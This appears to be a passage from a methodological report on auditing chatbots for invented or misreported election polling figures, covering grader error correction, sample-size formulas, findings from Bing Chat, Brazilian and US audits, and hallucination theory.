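Corrected for chance, the agreement is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Readers should see both this figure and the raw agreement of 0.95.

### Using AI models as graders

An audit with thousands of figures may need an AI model to do some of the grading. The model must be given the reference record, or it may reject a real poll as invented or accept a false number that looks plausible. Even with the record, it can match a number to the wrong party or skip a row in a long table. One safeguard is to require the model to name the matching entry for every figure it accepts, so that an ordinary program can check whether the entry contains that number.

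People then need to grade a random sample of the same figures, including ones the AI grader accepted. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items and agreed with their AI grader on 98.7 percent. But for most of their tests, they reviewed only answers the grader had marked wrong or could not read, so their review shows little about wrong answers it had accepted. Another useful test is to change numbers in copies of correct answers and count how many changes the grader catches.

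High accuracy can still produce a misleading rate if invented figures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 figures are invented, and the AI grader catches 95 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the others. It will flag 19 invented figures and about 20 that are not invented. The apparent rate is 3.9 percent, almost double the true rate of 2 percent. If the hand-graded sample gives good estimates of both kinds of error, the auditor can correct for them:

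true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

With these numbers, (0.0386 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) gives 0.02 again.

De la Fuente and colleagues come close to counting invented numbers. Their AI grader coded the answers to 600 leading questions about election controversies and flagged "fabricated figures" of any kind, not just polling figures. Analysts reviewed the grader's main codes in a 5 percent sample, about 30 answers, and judged them 92 to 100 percent accurate, but they did not check the flags.

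The Algorithms+Elections Project used two AI judges from different companies, without telling either one which answers had drawn on the user's memory. Using two judges is a sensible precaution against errors peculiar to one model, but both can accept the same plausible false number, so human checks are still needed.

### Three different rates

"How often does it invent polling figures?" can mean three things. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 300 questions, with these made-up results:

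| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 300 | 300 |
| Answers that give a polling figure | 180 | 60 |
| Answers with at least one invented figure | 36 | 18 |
| Polling figures in total | 720 | 150 |
| Invented figures | 54 | 30 |
| **Rate per answer** | 12% | 6% |
| **Rate per answer that gives a figure** | 20% | 30% |
| **Rate per figure** | 7.5% | 20% |

The rate per answer is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions will receive an invented figure. B's rate is half of A's, but only because B usually gives no figure. The rate per answer that gives a figure is higher for B, so someone who gets a figure from B is more likely to have been misled than someone who gets one from A. The rate per figure is the chance that a number picked at random from the answers is invented. It tends to look low for chatbots that copy out long tables of real results.

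An audit should publish all three, with the counts behind them, and do the same for misreported, outdated and false-source figures. The failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of election answers in an audit by Forum AI failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, but neither figure is a rate of invented polls.

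### How many answers are enough

Bing Chat gave wrong answers about the latest Bavarian polls nine times out of 12, or 75 percent. For such a small sample, the Wilson interval is a better guide to the uncertainty than the usual margin-of-error formula. If p is the observed share and n the number of answers, its 95 percent limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

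For nine wrong answers out of 12, the interval runs from about 47 to 91 percent, so the chatbot may have been wrong anywhere from about half the time to nearly always. The interval applies only to that question in those weeks, and it covers every kind of wrong answer about polls, not just invented figures.

A larger audit can choose its precision in advance. For an expected rate p and a margin of error d, the number of independent answers needed is

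n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

If the rate of invented figures is near 30 percent, estimating it to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence takes 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.0025, or about 323 answers. To estimate the rate only among answers that give a figure, all 323 must contain one. If 60 percent of answers do, the audit needs to collect about 538.

Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong the next time. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of answers needed:

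design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per question and ρ (rho) measures how alike the runs are, from 0 for no more alike than chance to 1 for identical.

Data from Wang and colleagues suggest how large ρ can be. In the ChatGPT app, GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 55.4 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 86.2 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 50.6 percent agreement, so the formula for kappa gives a ρ of about 0.72.

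With five runs per question, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.72 = 3.88, which raises the required number of answers from 323 to about 1,253. That is roughly 250 questions asked five times each, so the auditor writes about 70 fewer questions but has to collect more than 900 extra answers. It is usually better to write more questions and repeat each one two or three times, which is enough to estimate ρ. The value for polls may well differ from 0.72, since the tests behind that figure had search turned off, and a small pilot can give a better estimate.

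Figures in the same answer are not independent either. A chatbot that invents one party's result may invent the whole row, so 720 figures from 180 answers contain much less information than 720 independent ones. The bootstrap method deals with both problems. A computer draws questions at random from the audit, with replacement, keeps all the answers and figures for each, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting rates form the interval.

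An audit that finds no invented figures does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 5 percent, 60 independent answers would all be clean about 4.6 percent of the time, so zero errors in 60 cannot rule out a rate just under 5 percent. When no errors are found, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent answers, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 clean answers. If the 60 answers came from 12 questions asked five times each, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.72 between answers to the same question, they would provide only as much information as about 15 independent answers, and the true rate could be as high as 18 percent.

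## What audits of real elections have found

The most thorough published evidence on how chatbots handle election polls still comes from 2023, when AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Bing Chat. Researchers have since asked newer chatbots many more questions, but mostly about voting rules and candidates, so their error rates do not show how often chatbots invent polls.

### Bing Chat before three elections

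AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Microsoft's Bing Chat on the first elections in Germany and Switzerland after its launch: the Bavarian and Hessian state elections of 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election of 22 October. From 21 August to 2 October, they used automated browsers with German and Swiss internet addresses to ask questions in German, French and English. The browsers had no search history and used the chatbot's default "Balanced" setting, so the answers should resemble what a first-time visitor saw.

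Of the 1,374 answers they graded, 416 were accurate, 538 were evasive and 420 contained a factual error. Answers with errors made up 31 percent of the total, and 50 percent of the 836 that were not evasive.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong | Wrong, share of all | Wrong, share of non-evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 221 | 279 | 292 | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 60 | 187 | 76 | 24% | 56% |
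| English | 259 | 135 | 72 | 52 | 20% | 28% |
| **All** | 1,374 | 416 | 538 | 420 | 31% | 50% |

When Bing Chat answered a question, it was wrong about as often in French as in German. Errors made up a much smaller share of all its French answers because it evaded 58 percent of the French questions. Counting evasive answers also hides most of the difference between Bavaria and Switzerland. Errors made up 27 percent of all answers about Bavaria and 31 percent of those about Switzerland, but 39 and 64 percent when evasive answers are excluded.

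The 50 percent figure is somewhat too high as an estimate of how often Bing Chat was wrong when it gave information. Some answers graded as evasive gave correct information with a warning that it might be incomplete or out of date, and a more generous grader would have called them accurate.

The totals also depended on which questions were repeated. Two Swiss questions, about who was running for parliament and who would join the Federal Council (the country's seven-member government), accounted for 174 of the 744 Swiss answers. Two easier questions in their place would have lowered Switzerland's overall error rate.

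### Nine wrong answers about Bavarian polls

Bing Chat failed to describe the latest Bavarian polls correctly in nine of 12 answers, or 75 percent. On Bavarian questions in general, 96 of its 359 answers, or 27 percent, contained errors. The 12 poll answers all came from repeating one question, so they are not independent tests, but the gap is still hard to explain by chance. It is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot's general error rate applies to its answers about polls.

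The nine wrong answers understated some parties and made others look more likely to enter parliament than they were. The researchers also graded 42 answers about the latest Swiss polls and found some accurate, some evasive and some wrong. Across the three elections, some answers put the parties in a different order from the page they linked to, and others mixed numbers from several sources.

A chatbot can make false statements about polls without giving any numbers. When the researchers asked in French about the latest Swiss polls on 23 August, the answer gave no percentages and said only that two right-of-centre parties, the UDC and the PLR, were in the lead while the Greens and the Socialists were losing ground. A count of invented figures would not include this answer, even if the ranking were wrong.

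AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics also grouped Bing Chat's answers to their poll questions, across all three elections, by the websites it cited. Of 40 answers that cited English Wikipedia, 17 contained a factual error, as did 11 of 32 that cited Politico's European site and 12 of 31 that cited the poll tracker PolitPro. Errors were far more common with two German-language sites, appearing in 21 of 26 answers that cited dawum.de, which collects German polls, and 11 of 13 that cited the newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau*.

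By these numbers, Bing Chat gave at least 21 wrong answers about polls, so the problem went well beyond the nine from Bavaria. The numbers cannot be added up to get an overall error rate, because one answer can cite several sites and the chart covers only sites that turned up often in wrong answers.

Graders labeled entirely made-up answers "nonsensical", which is the closest any of these audits came to counting invented polling figures. They gave this label to about seven in ten poll answers that cited dawum.de and about eight in ten that cited the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, but to only one of the 40 that cited English Wikipedia. The language of the question may explain much of this gap, since Bing Chat was generally less accurate in German.

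The label does not show how often chatbots invented polls, because it applied to whole answers rather than individual numbers. The graders also did not report checking whether the numbers came from older polls or other parties.

Accuracy did not improve as the elections approached and more information appeared online, and one correct answer was no guarantee that the next would be correct. When the researchers asked who was running in Hesse, Bing Chat named two outdated candidates on 21 August, the right candidates on 24 August, and different outdated ones a week later. It answered that question correctly about one time in five.

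### The retest after Microsoft's changes

Shortly before the Bavarian and Hessian elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the questions that had produced bad answers, including the one about the last three Bavarian polls. Microsoft Germany replied that Bing Chat now based its responses on the top search results, and that the company had recently corrected some of the bad answers. It also advised people to use the stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but "Balanced" remained the default.

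About a month later the researchers asked the six questions again, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. They concluded that little had changed, which was true for several subjects. Bing Chat still got Swiss candidates wrong, and two of three answers about alleged corruption were made up. One of the made-up answers, about a Swiss politician and an airline, listed AlgorithmWatch's own website as a source.

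Answers about polls did improve, however. The new test produced two answers with Bavarian polling figures, and both were correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a chatbot that still got the question right only a quarter of the time would give two correct answers in a row one time in 16. Microsoft had also seen the exact question, and the election was over, so there were no new polls for the chatbot to miss. AlgorithmWatch later reported more reliable safeguards in Copilot's German answers, but safeguards can work by making the chatbot refuse to answer, so that result does not show how accurate the polling figures became.

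### Polls as a substitute for voting advice in Brazil

In Brazil, several chatbots have offered polls to people who wanted to know whom to vote for. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, ran two rounds of tests, called Boca de IA, before the country's October 2026 elections.

The researchers opened new free accounts on seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Claude) and started a fresh conversation for every question. They mostly asked which candidate was best for president, for governor in five states, or for dealing with crime, health or the economy. In a few questions they asked who was running or whether Brazilian voting was trustworthy, but they never asked for polls.

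ITS Rio's *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026) covers the first round of tests, in March. When the researchers asked whom to choose for president, DeepSeek declined to pick anyone and then supplied two polls. The AtlasIntel and Bloomberg poll had President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva at 45 percent and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro at 37.9 percent, and the Paraná Pesquisas poll had them at 39.8 and 33.1 percent. DeepSeek gave each poll's publication date and explained the difference between naming a candidate from a list and naming one unprompted. Grok used polls to rank the candidates for governor of São Paulo.

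By May, Claude was doing something similar. In March, it had answered the question about the best presidential candidate without naming any. In May, it still declined to choose but added an overview based on polls, including a five-point lead for Lula in an April Genial/Quaest poll.

People who never asked for polling figures may be less likely to check them than someone who wanted the numbers in the first place.

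ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), on the May round, describes a case in which Perplexity mixed polls with betting prices. The researchers had asked for the best candidate for president. The answer included a table of polls with columns for the pollster and the first-round leaders, but the first row came from Polymarket, a foreign prediction market. These were the first-round numbers:

| Source | Lula | Flávio Bolsonaro |
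|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 37.5% | 43.65% |
| AtlasIntel, April | 46.6% | 39.7% |
| Datafolha, April | 39% | 35% |
| BTG/Nexus, April | 41% | 36% |

A further row, for Quaest, had Lula ahead by five points without giving either candidate's share.

All the polls listed had Lula in front. The one row with Bolsonaro ahead, by six points, reflected traders' views of who was more likely to win, but a reader who took it for a poll would have thought the pollsters disagreed. In an election with a runoff, traders can think one candidate is more likely to win while more voters tell pollsters they would choose the other.

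The 43.65 is a borderline case of an invented polling figure. Perplexity correctly said elsewhere in the same answer that the number came from prediction markets, so a strict grader could accept that sentence and reject the table. An audit would need a written rule for such cases.

Perplexity also used the market in a state race, calling Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest candidate for governor of São Paulo and citing a probability of 82.5 percent alongside recent polls. ITS Rio objected that the question was about who was best, not who was most likely to win. Brazil's National Monetary Council had also banned the sale and trading of election prediction contracts in April 2026, which makes them an awkward source for a Brazilian voter.

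### Errors in the Brazilian answers

ITS Rio reports a 4 percent error rate for both rounds, but the samples were small. In March, seven chatbots each answered 13 questions, so 4 percent of the 91 answers is about four errors. In May, three of 84 answers had errors. Even if those 84 answers were independent, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent.

None of the errors ITS Rio describes involves a poll. In March, Perplexity denied that Brazil had a presidential election in 2026, DeepSeek listed a civil society organisation as a presidential candidate, and Meta AI failed to recognise that 2026 was the current year. The errors it describes from May were milder. DeepSeek and Perplexity each gave an incorrect or outdated party for a politician.

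That does not show that the polling figures were right. Neither report mentions checking them against the pollsters' releases or Brazil's official register of polls. A wrong percentage is also much harder to notice than a missing election. At least two sets of numbers in the published answers need checking.

In March, Perplexity gave two polling scenarios from Paraná Pesquisas. In the first, which included the governor Ratinho Júnior at 5.1 percent, Lula had 44.3 percent and Bolsonaro 40. In the second, without Ratinho Júnior, Lula had 40.5 percent and Bolsonaro 36.6. Removing a candidate normally frees votes for the others, but here both leading candidates lost more than three points. Perhaps the pollster added other candidates to the second scenario, or Perplexity swapped the labels.

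The second set of odd figures is in the May table, where the Datafolha row has whole numbers for the first round but 45.8 to 45.5 percent for the runoff. Pollsters usually round all the results of a survey the same way, so the runoff numbers may belong to a different poll. Neither set proves an error, but an audit of polls would have to address both, and ITS Rio does not comment on either.

The researchers were also lenient about some other facts. They recorded no errors for ChatGPT in March, although one of its answers named former president Jair Bolsonaro among the figures in the presidential debate without mentioning that he was barred from running. The answer included a warning that the names could change, but a stricter grader might have counted the omission as an error, which would have raised the rate above 4 percent.

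### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

ITS Rio was mainly interested in ranking, because Brazil's Superior Electoral Court had just restricted it. Resolution 23.755/2026, which the court published in March 2026 after the first round of tests, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties, even if a user asks. They also may not express electoral preferences or favour anyone indirectly through automated answers.

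The court has not yet clarified how broadly the four verbs apply. ITS Rio found no settled case law and chose a strict reading, under which any ranking breaks the rule, whatever the criterion. A chatbot that copies a Datafolha poll correctly and lists the candidates from highest to lowest could therefore get the same mark as one that invents the percentages or tells people whom to choose. This makes the ranking rate weak evidence of whether the numbers were accurate.

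On that strict reading, ranking became more common after the ban. The average share of answers with a ranking rose from 66 percent in March to 78 percent in May:

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Meta AI accounts for most of the rise. The average for the other six fell from 77 to 74 percent. Meta replaced its Llama models with a new line called Muse in April, and ITS Rio suggests this may explain Meta AI's increase. The overall rise is therefore weak evidence that companies in general ignored the rule, though there is no sign of broad compliance.

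The share of answers that referred to the press or to polls also rose, from 55 to 75 percent. ITS Rio counted the two together, so it is unclear how many answers contained a polling figure. Without that number, nobody can calculate the error rate among answers that gave one, even by checking every percentage.

### Audits of other election questions

Several U.S. audits are much larger than the Brazilian one, but they mainly tested whether chatbots help people vote.

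Forum AI, a company led by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, covering elections and several other subjects. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained at least one factual error. This is the highest general error rate in the 2026 audits, but it may be due as much to the choice of questions as to the chatbots, since questions about disputed news events leave more room for error than questions about how to register.

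States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) is at the other end of the range. The organisation asked ChatGPT and Google AI about registration, election dates, voting by mail, candidates and the counting of results. In September and October 2025 it found errors in 8.2 percent of 281 ChatGPT answers and 6.9 percent of 216 Google answers. In January and February 2026 it collected 402 answers and found none. (The report's "polling location" question is about where to vote and has nothing to do with opinion polls.)

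The fall to zero is real progress, but part of it comes from answers that contained almost no information. Around 2 February, Google AI began replacing its written summaries of election topics with a list of links and nine words of standard text, which cannot include a wrong registration deadline or an invented poll. All 79 answers in one of the three test conditions took this form, as did many in another. The second round also covered only three states, down from six.

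ChatGPT kept writing full-length answers, and none contained an error, but many were incomplete. It left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. A chatbot could similarly report two favourable polls correctly and omit five others. An audit that checked only whether each figure was real would miss that omission.

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, which produced 900 answers in each language. Of the English answers, 12 percent were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 18 percent of the Spanish answers. Another 16 percent of the English answers were correct but incomplete in a way that could cause trouble for a voter. The headline rate of 29 percent combines the outdated, inaccurate and incomplete English answers, and differs slightly from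 the sum of these figures because of rounding.

They also asked leading questions about election controversies, such as alleged voting by non-citizens. The chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim in about nine out of ten answers. But journalists had already investigated these well-known controversies, whereas they usually haven't checked a new polling figure for a state legislature race. The unchecked flags for fabricated figures also don't show how often chatbots invent polling numbers.

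Some errors in voting answers suggest what might go wrong with polls. DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 answers and gave dates from the 2024 election in 15. A model that gets the year wrong could easily present an old poll as the latest. Answers without citations were also much worse, with only a third complete. The researchers thought the model had probably not searched the web for those answers, and a missing search would matter even more for recent polls.

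The choice of states probably raised the error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues picked several of them because their rules had recently changed or were before the courts, and they warn that the results do not describe typical performance nationwide.

The largest of these audits comes closest to covering polls. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers about 63 close races that the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned by late October. Dewey Digital, the firm that did the work, took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, a sensible way to find out what voters want to know. Topics included projected winners, candidates' backgrounds and voting rules.

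In a sample from October, 5.1 percent of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers to questions about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated. Gardner gives no separate rate for projected winners.

Error rates differed widely between chatbots, so a voter's choice of chatbot mattered a great deal. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. If all seven chatbots had supplied the same number of answers, the error rate would be about 13 percent for those two and just under 2 percent for the other five. The actual rates depend on how many answers each chatbot supplied.

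The table lists the audits by date. Their error rates are not comparable because each audit used different questions and defined errors differently.

| Audit | Date | Chatbots | Subjects | Answers with an error | Polls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics | Aug–Oct 2023 | Bing Chat | Candidates, parties, polls and voting in three elections | 31% of 1,374 | Yes; 9 of 12 wrong for Bavaria |
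| States United, round 1 | Sept–Oct 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Voting rules and candidates in six US states | 8.2% of 281 (ChatGPT), 6.9% of 216 (Google) | No |
| States United, round 2 | Jan–Feb 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | The same, in three states | 0% of 402 | No |
| ITS Rio, round 1 | March 2026 | Seven | Best candidates and trust in voting in Brazil | 4% of 91 | Not asked, but some answers gave them |
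| Forum AI, as told by Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | News, including elections | Nearly 36% of election answers | Unclear |
| ITS Rio, round 2 | May 2026 | Seven | Nearly the same as in March | 4% of 84 | Not asked, but some answers gave them |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six | Voting rules in ten US states | 12% of 900 in English, 18% of 900 in Spanish | No |
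| Gardner | October 2026 sample | Seven | Candidates, projected winners and voting in 63 US races | 5.1% overall, 13.9% on how to vote | Projected winners, without a separate rate |

The rates in the error column come mostly from different tests, so together they do not show a trend. The rate of nearly 36 percent from May 2026 does not show that chatbots had become worse than Bing Chat was in 2023, nor does the 5.1 percent from October show that they improved sevenfold over the summer. Only States United and ITS Rio repeated roughly the same test, and one found a large improvement while the other found no change.

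### Betting markets in answers about who is winning

All seven products commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi when Dewey Digital asked who was winning a race, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's reporting for NPR. So Perplexity's use of Polymarket in Brazil was part of a wider pattern.

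Chatbots can cite a prediction market without error, but presenting a market price as a poll result is a mistake, and nobody has published a count of how often it happens. If every major chatbot regularly reads pages full of percentages that look like poll results, chatbots now have many chances to make this mistake, which hardly existed in the 2023 audit.

The same problem can arise with correct links. States United cites a study for *The New York Times* in which 37 to 56 percent of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, made claims that the linked sources did not support. The study used general questions, not election questions, but its result suggests that the mismatch between numbers and linked pages seen in Bing Chat's answers was not limited to that early product.

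### How the companies replied

The companies have disputed the tests more often than the individual errors. Anthropic told reporters that it would welcome a chance to review Forum AI's data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request is reasonable, since outsiders cannot judge a 36 percent error rate without seeing the questions and the grading. Even-handedness is different from accuracy, because a chatbot can invent figures for both parties equally.

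In its reply to the audit by Innovating for the Public Good, the company added a usage figure to its objection about the developer interface. In a sample from 21 to 27 September 2026, about 0.01 percent of Claude conversations in the United States contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The figure does not cover people who ask who is ahead, which may well be the more common question.

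NPR had run its own small test. Reporters posed as New York voters and pressed five chatbots for a list of candidates, and four eventually gave one. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not show how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair for the persistent follow-up questions, but it does not apply to Dewey Digital's questions, which came from real searches.

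Bot Mutiny also reports that Microsoft said, without giving details, that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Meta pointed to more than $30 billion in spending on safety and security over ten years. SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not respond.

None of these replies from 2026 mentions polls. The nearest thing to a measure against false percentages is OpenAI's announced plan to show live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night in the United States and Brazil in autumn 2026. This should make ChatGPT less likely to give false vote shares as results come in, but it doesn't address polling figures in the months before.

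### How often it happens today

No audit described here gives a rate of invented polling figures for any chatbot that people use now. The general error rates cannot narrow it down much either, as a simple calculation shows. Let e be the share of all answers that are wrong and s the share of answers that are about polls. Even if every wrong answer were about polls, the error rate for polls could be no higher than

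e / s.

Gardner's overall rate of clear errors is 5.1 percent. If one answer in ten was about who was winning, the error rate for those answers could be anywhere from zero to 51 percent (0.051 / 0.1). If it was one answer in four, the upper limit would be about 20 percent. These limits assume that the graders checked every polling figure and caught every false one. They also cover all wrong answers, including those with outdated or misreported figures, so the rate of invented figures would be lower.

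The direct measurements in these audits, including the nine wrong answers out of 12 about Bavaria, apply to a product that no longer exists in that form. Chatbots have become more capable since 2023, and a small follow-up test of Bing Chat found better answers about polls within weeks. A leading chatbot with search turned on now probably gets the polls right much more often than one time in four, at least for a national race with plenty of coverage. That judgment rests on indirect evidence, and the Brazilian answers show that plausible numbers can go unchecked in an audit.

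There is less reason for confidence about local races, languages other than English, and answers written without a search. De la Fuente and colleagues found more errors in Spanish answers about voting rules. In Gardner's data, the chatbots failed to answer 32 percent of questions about voting in Spanish and 14 percent of the same questions in English. If they also leave more polling questions unanswered in Spanish, Spanish speakers might get fewer invented figures per question, but any figure they do get might still be more likely to be invented.

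Much of the material for a better estimate already exists. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have published their questions and labels, and Gardner announced in October that the final collection would contain more than 300,000 answers. Researchers with access to the answers about projected winners could check each percentage against the polls published at the time, without asking chatbots any new questions.

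## Finding out why a chatbot gave a false figure

A false polling figure can come from what the model retained from its training text or from the chatbot's web search. An investigator can seldom tell which from the wrong number alone. When Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler at 4 percent, it may have made the number up or read the FDP's row in a real table, and nobody can rerun that version to check. With a current chatbot, an investigator can usually tell the two causes apart by asking the same question with search off, with search on, and with the correct poll table pasted in.

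### Asking the question three ways

In the made-up state described earlier, Alder's poll of 2–5 May had the River Party at 14 percent, and Birch's poll of 9–12 May had it at 16. Suppose someone asks a chatbot on 15 May for the party's latest result, and it answers "21 percent, according to Birch". An investigator then asks the question 20 times under each condition, always in a new conversation, and gets these made-up results:

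| Answer | Search off | Search on | Table pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (correct) | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 14% (Alder's older poll) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Another number | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| No figure | 9 | 1 | 0 |

If the model's training text ends in January 2026, it contains no poll from May, so all 11 figures the model gave with search off were guesses, and the two correct ones were lucky. With search on, the five answers of 14 percent probably came from a search that found a page about Alder's poll and missed Birch's. The two other numbers may be guesses made when the search found nothing useful. With the table pasted in, every answer was right, so the model can read these results correctly when it has them.

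This chatbot's search misses new polls, and its model fills the gaps with guesses. Fixing only the search would not stop the guessing about races that have no polls.

If the chatbot still makes errors with the table pasted in, the model is misreading the table or miswriting the answer. If it gives 9 percent with search both off and on, the model may be repeating the 2022 election result from memory despite having a newer page. The newer page may also contain the old result, so the investigator has to open it to check.

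Twenty runs with the table pasted in and twenty without are enough to detect a large difference. If the table had no effect, a gap as large as 12 correct answers against 20 would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. With five runs each, a gap of the same proportions (three correct answers against five) would arise by chance nearly half the time.

The wording, the model and the day should stay the same across conditions, and the pasted table should include the interview dates. If an app has no switch for search, the investigator can tell the chatbot not to search and discard any answer that has links. Asking the chatbot to explain its mistake is much less useful, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the number, and the explanation can be just as wrong.

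### Why models rarely remember a poll

A model can work out that 2.35 is less than 8.75 without having seen the two numbers together, because a rule covers every such pair, but no rule gives the year *The Shining* came out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses similar examples to distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from its training text.

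The exact figure in a poll is mostly arbitrary. Past results suggest that the River Party has between 10 and 20 percent support, but a model can't work out from them that the figure is 16. Guesses based on those results tend to be believable, which makes the model's errors harder to notice.

The model may also have had little chance to learn the number. Hundreds of articles may report a national poll, while a poll for a seat in a state legislature may appear in one local newspaper. Even frequent coverage has a drawback, because a sentence like "The latest poll puts the Freie Wähler at" has had dozens of correct endings over the years, and the model has to connect each one with a date.

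### The argument about rare facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why models make up arbitrary facts. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained further to act as a chatbot. The paper proves that a base model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true.

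The proof uses the model as a judge of truth. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half false ones picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ.

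The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their probability in the training distribution. Training on text prediction tends to make δ small. For a poll that the model has never seen, "16 percent" and "21 percent" look equally plausible, so the judge misjudges about half the statements. Doubling that error rate gives one, so the model will nearly always be wrong about such polls if it gives a number.

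The next step is to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's, which is to count the facts that appear exactly once. If 20 out of 100 poll reports concern a poll that no other report mentions, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next report will concern a poll missing from the collection. They call this share the singleton rate. With a singleton rate s, N training examples and at least E wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with 99 percent probability, at least

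s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose that 20 percent of facts appear once, N is 100 million and δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 18 percent for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers, and 8.5 percent for a poll question with 20 believable wrong percentages. The 8.5 percent is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that polls are easy. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 19 percent on the poll question, so the lowest rate calibrated models can achieve is between 8.5 and about 19 percent.

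Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total. This made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of false statements, as expected from the theory.

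### What the argument leaves out

The theorem is about base models, but voters use chatbots that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also rejects the idea that they are inevitable.

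*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which bad scoring only amplifies. For polls, Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a chatbot can always answer "I have no poll for that race," and no theorem forces it to give a percentage instead.

The theorem's assumptions fit polls only loosely. It treats every possible answer as equally likely, but after polls of 14 and 16 percent, a result of 15 is far more likely than 40. Uzunoglu and colleagues criticise the same kind of assumption in Kalai and Vempala's earlier, 2024 version of the theory, pointing out that under that version's assumptions a model could almost never say anything both new and true.

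Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models that had seen more one-off facts made more correct discoveries. They also prove that the rate of false statements accompanying such discoveries depends on how likely each candidate is to be true. If a believable guess about a poll has a 20 percent chance of being right, the model will produce, on average, one correct guess for every four wrong ones. A correct number with search off is therefore weak evidence that the model memorized the poll.

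The 2024 version also has an odd definition of a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents the training text is drawn from, whether or not it is true. If those documents included an article about Median Strategies' fake poll in Los Angeles, a model that repeated the poll's figures would not be hallucinating by this definition. The framework can therefore help explain figures that a model invents, but not those it repeats from a false source.

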